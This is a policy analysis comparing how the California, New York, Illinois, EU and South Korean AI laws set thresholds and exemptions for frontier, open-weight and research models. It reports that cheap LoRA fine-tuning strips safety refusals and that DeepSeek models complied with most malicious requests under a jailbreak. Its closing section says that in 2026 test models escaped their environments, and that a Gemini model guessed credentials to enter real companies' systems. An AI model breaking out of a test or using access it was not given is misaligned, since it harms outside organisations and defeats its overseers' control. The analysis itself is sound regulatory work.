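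The July version imposed no duties on developers below the revenue floor, but the final act imposes the lighter duties on those that have crossed 10^26. The September amendments therefore relieved companies earning between $100 million and $500 million of the heavier duties and added some duties for companies earning less than $100 million.

Raising the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million may have helped nobody at the time, because it is hard to name a developer above 10^26 FLOP that was then earning between those amounts. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met both the compute and revenue tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

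The saving for such a company would also be small. If compliance costs about $1.5 million for a model, near the top of the published estimates, that is 1.5% of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.3% for one earning $500 million. A company that has spent $110 million or more on a training run can probably afford another $1.5 million. The case for the higher floor is stronger if compliance costs much more than these estimates.

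### The same floor in New York and Illinois

New York's original bill used a test based on spending on compute and, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. The spending test would have covered a laboratory with large funds and no customers. New York dropped it when it adopted California's revenue floor.

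Illinois also uses the $500 million revenue floor, but companies that cross it there will also need a yearly independent audit, though few would turn away customers to avoid one.

### Relief without an exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act has no revenue floor. A provider that puts a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the European market must meet the systemic-risk duties even if it has no revenue. The Act gives small firms lighter terms but does not exempt them.

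EU law treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. In 2025 the Commission added a class called small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a laboratory with 50 employees, no sales and €2 billion in cash counts as small or medium-sized.

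The Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small providers of general-purpose models to comply. Article 56 requires reporting commitments under the code of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity. Small firms and small mid-caps may therefore be exempt from some reporting under the code's safety chapter, but not from assessing the risks of their models.

Most of the Act's firmer concessions for small firms apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Small firms may file simplified technical documentation for those systems, and Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum. Article 101, which governs fines on providers of general-purpose models, has no such clause. Where the limits are 3% of turnover and €15 million, a small firm with €40 million in turnover could be fined at most €1.2 million over a hiring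 tool, but up to €15 million over a general-purpose model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have given small mid-caps the simplified documentation and lower fines that small firms already had. These changes would help a mid-sized maker of hiring software but do little for a mid-sized developer of a systemic-risk model.

### Cases that a revenue floor handles badly

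A developer can raise enough money for very large training runs before it has any revenue. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and the company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Reflection AI, which plans to release open-weight models, raised the same amount that October. At $200 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, each had raised enough for at least ten. None had released a model of that size by the end of 2025.

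If one of them trains such a model while earning less than $500 million, California will treat it as a small developer. Wiener defended the revenue floor at the September hearing by saying that start-ups lack the resources of Google or OpenAI. That is true of most start-ups, but $1.5 million is less than 0.1% of $2 billion.

The gap is wider for a laboratory that doesn't release its models. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, and only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A smaller laboratory could train a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and use it for its own research without publishing anything about it.

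The FRONTIER Act would not fully close this gap, because its $50 million revenue requirement would exempt a laboratory with no sales, no matter how much it spent.

SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a retailer with $30 billion in sales controls a laboratory of 50 people that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory is a large frontier developer from the start. This seems right, because the parent can pay for compliance, and a group could otherwise put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with no income to stay below the revenue floor.

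The rule probably made xAI a large frontier developer when SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Its own revenue was small for a developer of its scale, but in March 2025 it bought the social network X, whose sales that year were well above $500 million.

Under SB 53, an investor's revenue counts toward a developer's total only if the investor controls the developer. Alphabet and Nvidia have both invested in Safe Superintelligence, for example, but investment alone does not add their revenue to its total. SB 53 does not define control, so lawyers could argue about whether an investor with a 40% stake and several board seats has it.

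If a developer's revenue for 2026 passes $500 million in mid-December, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, possibly before its accountants have closed the books. The statute gives it no extra time to publish a framework. But a developer that starts selling in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year keeps its lighter duties until January 2028. EU law is more lenient, since a company generally loses its small-firm status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row.

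The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) complains that fast-growing start-ups reach the revenue floor too soon. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup?* cites a company with few employees that reached a $500 million run rate in about 15 months, and says California's law, SB 53, would put it in the same category as Google and Meta. A run rate is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, while SB 53 counts actual revenue over a calendar year.

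The heavier duties can begin well after a company's run rate passes $500 million, because SB 53 counts sales in the previous calendar year. Suppose a company launches in January and its monthly sales grow by the same amount each month. It reaches a $500 million run rate in March of its second year, after total sales of only about $330 million. Its sales are about $217 million in the first calendar year and $617 million in the second, so the heavier duties begin the following January, nine months after the run rate passed that level. They apply only if the company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that builds its product on somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

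Assembly Member Joe Patterson asked at the same hearing how the law would bind companies outside California, and Wiener answered that it applies to anyone doing business in the state. But if a foreign developer keeps its accounts private, the attorney general would still have to show in court that the developer's group earned more than $500 million.

Audited accounts would be enough to check a listed company's revenue. DeepSeek's revenue would be much harder to check, because the company is private and its founder also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count as an affiliate's. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, and a revenue test doesn't meet that standard for private firms. South Korea's rule on foreign companies includes a useful alternative test, a million daily users in the country, which outsiders can estimate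 from app and web traffic.

### The investor's case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for revenue thresholds on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, where one is an investing partner and the other heads AI policy. The firm has a direct interest in the question because it has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which a revenue floor exempts but a research spending test might cover.

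Their best argument is that it is hard to decide what a model cost. One company may train the original model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may apply reinforcement learning. If the second spends $10 million on top of a model that cost the first $40 million, lawmakers have to decide whether its model cost $10 million or $50 million, and the second company may not know how much the first spent.

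Appenzeller and Perault give the example of a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's own system. They estimate that the final run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind it cost close to $1 billion. A training-cost test could produce either figure, depending on its accounting rules. A revenue test avoids this problem, because a company knows what its customers paid.

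They also argue that by the time a company has revenue, it can afford lawyers. Appenzeller, who sits on the boards of start-ups, describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training. For them, the main burden of compliance is time. The Future Society's estimate for testing a model assumed five extra people for three months, which would nearly double such a company's staff. Some of these teams raise more than $100 million, so they could train a model with close to 10^26 FLOP.

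The argument is weaker on where to set the floor. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that used $5 million, and suggest borrowing thresholds from competition policy, such as the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill on online markets. They also mention a Texas proposal with a floor of $100 billion. Either floor would have exempted most of the developers that prompted the safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue far below $100 billion in 2025. Alphabet's was about $400 billion, so the federal figure, used as a revenue floor, would have exempted Google as well.

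Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on how many paying customers its maker has. The California legislature conceded this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk. The trade groups made the same point in their letter, citing DeepSeek and quoting the governor's working group, which considered generic tests of a developer's size "generally undesirable".

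The working group also worried that size tests would catch large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this by requiring a compute test as well as a size test, since a bank experimenting with AI will not train a model above 10^26 FLOP. The first problem remains, however. At the September hearing Diane Dixon, a Republican member, asked about dangerous actors who earn less than $500 million, and Wiener conceded that the bill was "striking a balance".

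Appenzeller and Perault would reply that the law should punish harmful uses of AI by developers of any size, and that thresholds should decide only who does the paperwork. That position is consistent, but it means giving up early warning, because a rule against using AI to make a pathogen applies only after somebody has tried.

### Counting research spending instead

Ball argued against compute thresholds in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies by their spending on AI research and development instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so a company that spends heavily on software for insurance claims would not be covered.

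Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI laboratory is more like a bank than a drug maker. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. Much of what could go wrong at a laboratory likewise involves no single model. A spy might steal a training method, or the developer might run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold. It might also have one model that is a skilled agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one that has the knowledge, which would be dangerous if used together.

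A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about training compute. For example, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train an equally strong model with far less compute. A compute rule has to specify whether the second model is covered because the first one was. This question doesn't arise under a spending rule, because the duties apply to the company.

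For now, the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the proposed $1 billion research spending threshold may be roughly equivalent. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $110 million to $200 million, the whole project could cost $1.1 billion to $2 billion, just above the proposed spending threshold. The two thresholds will diverge as chips improve. If the run costs $45 million in three years and the rest of the project becomes proportionally cheaper, a developer could cross 10^26 FLOP for about $450 million, well below $1 billion.

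This test is better at covering companies that have capital but no revenue, though it still misses some. A laboratory that raised $3 billion and spends it over two years is covered. One that raised $2 billion and spreads it over three years spends about $670 million a year and is not. A lower threshold would cover it. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, which would include many more start-ups.

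The retailer's laboratory would be exempt if it spent $200 million a year, even though its parent could easily pay. The sample wording also omits affiliates, so a group could split $1.2 billion of research between two subsidiaries and keep both below the threshold. Legislators could fix that by borrowing SB 53's definition.

Counting planned spending solves most of the timing problem, because a company that budgets $1.5 billion for the year is covered from January. It also creates a new problem, since a company can say that its plans changed.

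A research-spending test would be even harder to apply to foreign developers than a revenue test, because ordinary accounts do not separate research on general-purpose AI from other research. Accounting can also change the result for domestic companies. A company that rents $1.5 billion of computing in a year has clearly spent that much, but one that buys chips for the same price and writes them off over five years might argue that it spent only $300 million that year.

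Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could combine tests. Anthropic's (2026) 10^25 proposal does this by requiring either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. It restores the spending alternative that California dropped in 2025, and it counts only AI revenue, so the retailer's other sales would not count.

The table applies four tests to six invented developers. The revenue-only column uses California's $500 million floor and counts affiliates' revenue, which is far stricter than the floors Appenzeller and Perault mention. "Full" means the heavier duties attached to the test, and "light" means SB 53's lower tier.

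| Developer | SB 53: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Revenue alone, above $500 million | Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion in AI research | Anthropic: 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue or research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales; 2 × 10^26 FLOP; spends $1.2 billion a year | Light | Missed | Full | Full |
| Retailer's laboratory; 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP; spends $200 million a year | Full | Full | Missed | Missed |
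| Fast grower; 3 × 10^26 FLOP; earned $200 million last year and $1.5 billion this year; spends $1.2 billion | Light until January | Missed until January | Full | Full |
| Private foreign developer; 2 × 10^26 FLOP; unpublished accounts | Light, or full if the state can prove its revenue | Full if the state can prove its revenue | Full if the state can prove its spending | Full if the state can prove either |
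| Software company; 3 × 10^25 FLOP; earns $5 billion, including $600 million from AI; spends $400 million on AI research | Missed | Full | Missed | Full |
| Efficient developer of a dangerous model; 4 × 10^24 FLOP; earns $50 million; spends $60 million | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Adding a research spending test to SB 53's upper tier, as an alternative to the revenue test, would correct the results in the first and third rows. It would not burden any small firm, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research is large enough to comply. California would keep its affiliate rule, which handles the retailer's laboratory better than Anthropic's version does.

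Changing the dollar figures would not be a sensible way to cover the efficient developer in the last row. A floor low enough to include a company earning $50 million would also include a great many harmless companies, so finding that developer depends on testing what its model can do.

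## Exemptions for openly released models and the duties of those who modify them

A developer efficient enough to fall below every size threshold could also publish its model's weights. Anyone could then download, run and alter the model, and the developer could never recall it. The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers who do this, whatever their revenue. A company as large as Meta would get the same relief as a university laboratory if it released a model on qualifying terms.

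### What an open developer escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build the models into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers do not have to write the documentation, give the information to other firms or appoint a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

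According to Recital 104, one of the Act's explanatory passages, those two duties remain because people can learn little from published weights about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

The exemption saves developers a modest sum, probably well below The Future Society's estimate of €360,000 per model, which covered documentation and a quality system under a stricter draft of the rules. The saving matters most to developers of models near the bottom of the compute scale, where a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000. There are many such models. Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that may be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Only about 30 were above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

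### What counts as open and unpaid

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information to use them. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or makes very large users ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama does not qualify, even though hardly any company will ever reach that number. Developers may require credit, require altered versions to carry the same terms, and impose proportionate bans on uses that pose a significant risk to safety.

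*Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it doesn't require developers to publish their training data. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use, and gives Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples. The guidelines address the complaint about Llama. The Mistral example looks like a mistake, since Mistral released that model under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. The criticism about training data is right, and as a result outsiders can alter an exempt model but usually can't rebuild it.

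The model must also be free of charge. Under the Commission's interpretation, a developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users but not academics, if it requires users to buy support to get the model, or if the model is available only through a website that shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs it purely for security. Developers can still sell optional extras, including a premium version.

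These conditions make it hard for the developer of an open model to protect itself by contract. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, suggests that commercial developers use their licences to make anyone who releases a modified model take on the provider's duties. Orrick warns that the developer of an open model could lose its exemption by adding such terms, because licensees would no longer be free to modify and distribute the model.

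### Why the exemption ends at the upper tier

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, normally because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its provider must meet every obligation, including documentation. Under Recital 104, releasing the model openly does not exempt the provider at that level. Under another recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, developers who plan an open release should contact the AI Office early, since compliance measures may be "more difficult to implement" after release.

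The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. A company that sells access through its own servers can comply within hours, but an open developer can only take down its own copy. The duty to protect the weights from theft also serves no purpose once they are released. Nearly all the useful safety work on an open model therefore has to happen before publication.

### The American and South Korean laws

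None of the three American state laws has an open-source exemption, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds them very similar in scope. California's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, treat a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying", which plainly includes publishing the weights. A large developer that published the weights of a model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to produce the same framework and risk summaries as one that kept them closed.

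California and New York made their duties easier for open developers to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that critics attacked the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 as a barrier to open-source development. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. SB 53 dropped the requirement, and the framework that replaced it covers security only for unreleased weights. New York also narrowed its law, which helps small open models. Its original bill covered models distilled from larger ones, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

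South Korea seems to have no exemption for open models either, since its act excludes only AI for defence or national security. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes duties that last for the whole life of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including measures to protect users. It is hard to see how a developer could meet these duties for copies it doesn't control.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

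Most firms that work with open models modify models that others developed. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a firm takes on duties of its own, so the European Commission set a threshold in its guidelines. A firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a change this large probably alters the model's abilities or risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning.

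If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. These fallback thresholds are almost always stricter than ones based on the real figure, because the original models normally used more than 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, respectively.

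A start-up that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 64 rented H100 chips for two weeks would use about 21,500 chip-hours. At the speed and price assumed earlier in the report, that is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost $54,000. Meta trained the model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 500 times what the start-up would use. Reaching it would cost about $25 million.

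Suppose the same start-up instead fine-tunes a smaller open model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the developer published that figure, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2.6 million to reach. If the developer kept it secret and the start-up can't work it out, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $66,000. The start-up would still be below this lower threshold after two weeks but would cross it on the eighteenth day. The developer's secrecy makes the threshold 40 times lower, and the number of extra firms this affects depends on how many train with an amount of compute between the two thresholds.

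If the start-up crossed the line on a model below the systemic tier, its duties would be limited. It would have to document only its own changes and apply the copyright policy and training summary only to the data it added. If it released its version openly, it would not have to provide the documentation.

The consequences are heavier for a firm that continues training at scale. Suppose an open model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and a firm trains it further with 4 × 10^24, at a cost of about $8 million. That is half the original compute, so the firm becomes a provider. The Commission's counting rules also add the compute behind any weights a developer starts from, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The firm now has a systemic-risk model, although its own run used only 40% of the threshold. It must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious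 incidents, even if it publishes the model.

If the firm had stopped at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would still be above 10^25, at 1.05 × 10^25. But the firm's compute would be only 31% of the original model's, so it would not normally be a provider, and the original model would still be below the threshold. Nobody would owe the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission intervened, which it could do because the one-third rule is only indicative. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

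California has a similar gap at ten times the scale. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25, the combined total exceeds the 10^26 threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and neither company has used that much. The Illinois General Assembly left those words out of its definition, so a court there might count the first company's training run toward the second company's total.

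The larger weakness of a compute test for modifiers is that the most worrying modification is very cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the model's refusals on one chip for less than $200. At $2.50 an hour, $200 buys 80 hours on an H100, or about 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 1/300 of the lowest fallback threshold. The Commission could not lower the threshold enough to cover this modification without also covering hobbyists, and someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to file the required training summary anyway.

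### Who gains and who carries the risk

The exemption directly benefits developers, but the wider case for it rests on the people who use their models. A university can study a model's internals, which closed developers rarely allow. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere. The start-up in the example gets a model that cost Meta tens of millions of dollars for the price of adapting it. People who can't pay for closed models, many of them in poorer countries, benefit most. Stability AI, which publishes open models, made much the same case in its submission *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* and added that such models reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

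The exemption removes the developer's duty to give documentation to firms that build on the model. A start-up using an open model therefore has no right to the documents it would receive with a closed one and must rely on what the developer publishes. However, the guidelines require developers to publish information on the model's capabilities, limitations and technical needs.

The risk from openly released models falls largely on people who neither develop nor use them. If a criminal uses an open model to break into a clinic's computers, the clinic and its patients bear the loss. The developer can't stop the criminal by closing an account, because using a downloaded model doesn't require one.

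### What open models could do in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. When a danger first appears in a closed model, regulators and everyone else have roughly that long to prepare before people can download a model that poses it.

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

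Filtering out dangerous knowledge is a better safeguard for an open model than teaching it to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge instead of simply switching off a refusal. But the filter on Moonshot's new Kimi model removed only about a sixth of its gain on a hacking test. The previous model scored 33%, while the new one scored 81% with the filter and would have scored 90.5% without it. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised.

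The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American federal testing body, evaluated open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so the figures are better evidence of how little protection an open release can have than of the current state of Chinese AI.

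In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not find them novel, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

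The table shows the training compute of some open-weight models. The Kimi K2 figure is the product of its active parameters, the number of words and word fragments in its training data, and the usual factor of six.

| Open-weight model | Training compute | EU systemic-risk line (10^25) | American and South Korean line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below | Below |
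| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably below | Below |
| Llama-3 70B (Meta, 2024) | Just under 10^25 FLOP | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above | Below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so R1 probably qualifies for the European exemption. DeepSeek would then not need a representative in the EU, and the Commission would have nobody in Europe to contact if the model caused problems. Outsiders can't work out which duties apply to K3.1 Pro, which is a problem because it is the most capable model in the table.

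### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open release reply that regulators should count only the harm a model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define this marginal risk as what people can do with the released model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. To estimate it, an analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence of what the open model changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps.

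The British warning supports this argument. Some of the attackers were using resold access to other models, so removing open models would have led more of them to buy such access. Defenders also know how to stop this kind of attack, and they can use the same free models to find security flaws in their own systems.

The argument is weaker in biology, because nobody can patch the human body the way a company patches a server. It also depends on what each release is compared with. If ten open models appear in succession and each raises the success rate of some attack by two percentage points over the last, no single release looks alarming, but together they add twenty points. The California and Illinois statutes partly settle which comparison applies. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is already public in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model",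 so a developer can cite a textbook in its defence but not a rival's model.

The marginal risk of openly releasing a model also has to include the developer's lost chance to respond to problems. Even if two models are equally good at hacking, a developer that keeps one on its own servers can watch for abuse and fix a weakness the day somebody finds it.

### Whether heavier duties would close the models

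The other reply is that if open developers face duties they can't meet, they may stop releasing their models and sell access instead. Small firms would then depend on a few suppliers who set the price and can change or withdraw the model.

Paperwork alone is unlikely to stop developers from releasing models openly. Compliance would add only around 5% to the cost of a $20 million training run, and a company gives up far more revenue by publishing a model than it would spend on documenting it. Duties that continue after release are a more serious threat, because open developers cannot monitor or recall copies that others have downloaded. A legislature that wants developers to keep openly releasing models above its threshold should require tests before release and drop its other requirements.

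Below the threshold, the European exemption requires no safety test. Adding one would cost a developer like DeepSeek little. The Future Society puts the cost of outside evaluation for a model at 10^24 FLOP at €101,000, about 1.5% of what a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost to rent. For a university training at 10^23 FLOP, the same test would cost more than half as much as the run, so the requirement would need to begin between these two amounts of compute, or start with a cheap automated screen.

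If stricter rules led Meta or Mistral to close their models while developers outside Europe's practical reach kept publishing, small firms would switch to those developers' open models. Judging by the 2025 American evidence, the replacements could be easier to misuse. Rules on hosting platforms might restrict some of them, but copies spread quickly. Moonshot let people use K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights. A mandatory interval like that, long enough for outside testing, would burden developers very little and could prevent a release that nobody can undo.

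## Exemptions for research and for testing before release

A waiting period like Moonshot's twelve days would impose a duty at a stage of development that European law mostly does not regulate. People use "research exemption" for two separate clauses of the AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which mainly helps universities. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any model before it reaches the market, which helps every developer, including OpenAI.

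### Universities and public laboratories

The word "sole" makes the scientific exclusion narrow. A model that a university trains to study how language models learn would qualify, but it would probably lose the exclusion if the university let companies build products on it. Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is open to commercial use. Its developers said they had built it with the Act's transparency rules in mind.

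New York instead exempts the institution, so an accredited university doing academic research has no duties, however large its model. Without this clause, Columbia would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, because its yearly revenue is far above $500 million. California's SB 53 has no such clause, so Stanford would owe the full set of duties if it trained a model that large.

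No university has come close to training a model with 10^26 operations. The table covers four of the largest models that universities, nonprofits and publicly funded laboratories had released by the end of 2025. As with Kimi K2, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words and word fragments).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
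|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, a research collaboration using a French public supercomputer | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | 4 times | 4% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Ai2, an American nonprofit | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12 times | 12% | 1.2% |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, funded by Abu Dhabi's government | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38 times | 38% | 3.8% |
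| Apertus 70B (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 times | 63% | 6.3% |

Exempting all four models would not reduce coverage under the American laws or in the EU's upper tier. All four exceed the EU's lowest compute threshold, but Apertus and OLMo 2 have standard open licences, so under the open-source exemption their developers would need only a copyright policy and a training summary. These developers already publish far more than that about their data.

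Smaller academic models often fall below even 10^23 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes a model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on a substantial dataset, as typically meeting that threshold. By the same arithmetic, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than Apertus used. With 1 trillion tokens, it would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

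Public money could change this. A successor to Apertus with two-thirds more compute would pass 10^25 FLOP and cost roughly $20 million in rented compute. But a university could already afford to train a model as capable as DeepSeek's R1 was in early 2025, since R1 used only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If such a model proved dangerous, the research exemptions would not be the reason it had avoided the rules that apply above the upper thresholds, because it would fall below those thresholds whoever trained it.

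### What the EU excludes before release

Article 2(8) exempts a company's own development work, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's guidelines seem to conflict with this exemption. PPC Land quotes them as saying that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the first and usually longest stage of training. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under Recitals 114 and 115, providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and ensure cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle. The Commission also expects providers to notify it when they are developing such a model.

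These rules are consistent if the early duties apply only when the model is later released. Suppose a company starts a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January and releases the model in September. It must then show that it had been assessing risks and guarding the weights since January, and the Commission could fault it for something it neglected in February. If the company cancels the release in August, it has put nothing on the market, and on this reading it never had these duties.

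The EU AI Act might cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and counts autonomous AI research among its most consequential uses. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring such models under the Act, and the objections to them. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", which might include an unreleased model that engineers in a Dublin office use every day.

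Recital 97 excludes models used in purely internal processes that don't affect other people's rights, but it also states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital can guide a court but can't create a duty by itself, so whether those obligations cover systemic-risk models used only internally stays open until a court decides.

### How SB 53 treats internal use

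California's law is clearer about unreleased models but requires less. SB 53 applies to developers from the day they start training a model with the intent to use more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries because the Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

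Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report. This is sensible, since otherwise it would have to publish a report before it could hire a tester. But the company also doesn't have to publish a report for a model that never leaves the company.

### The dispute over escaped tests

In 2026, several companies' tests reached computers that were not part of the tests. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google test in which a Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies. An Anthropic model also gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion for testing covers what happens after a model leaves the test environment.

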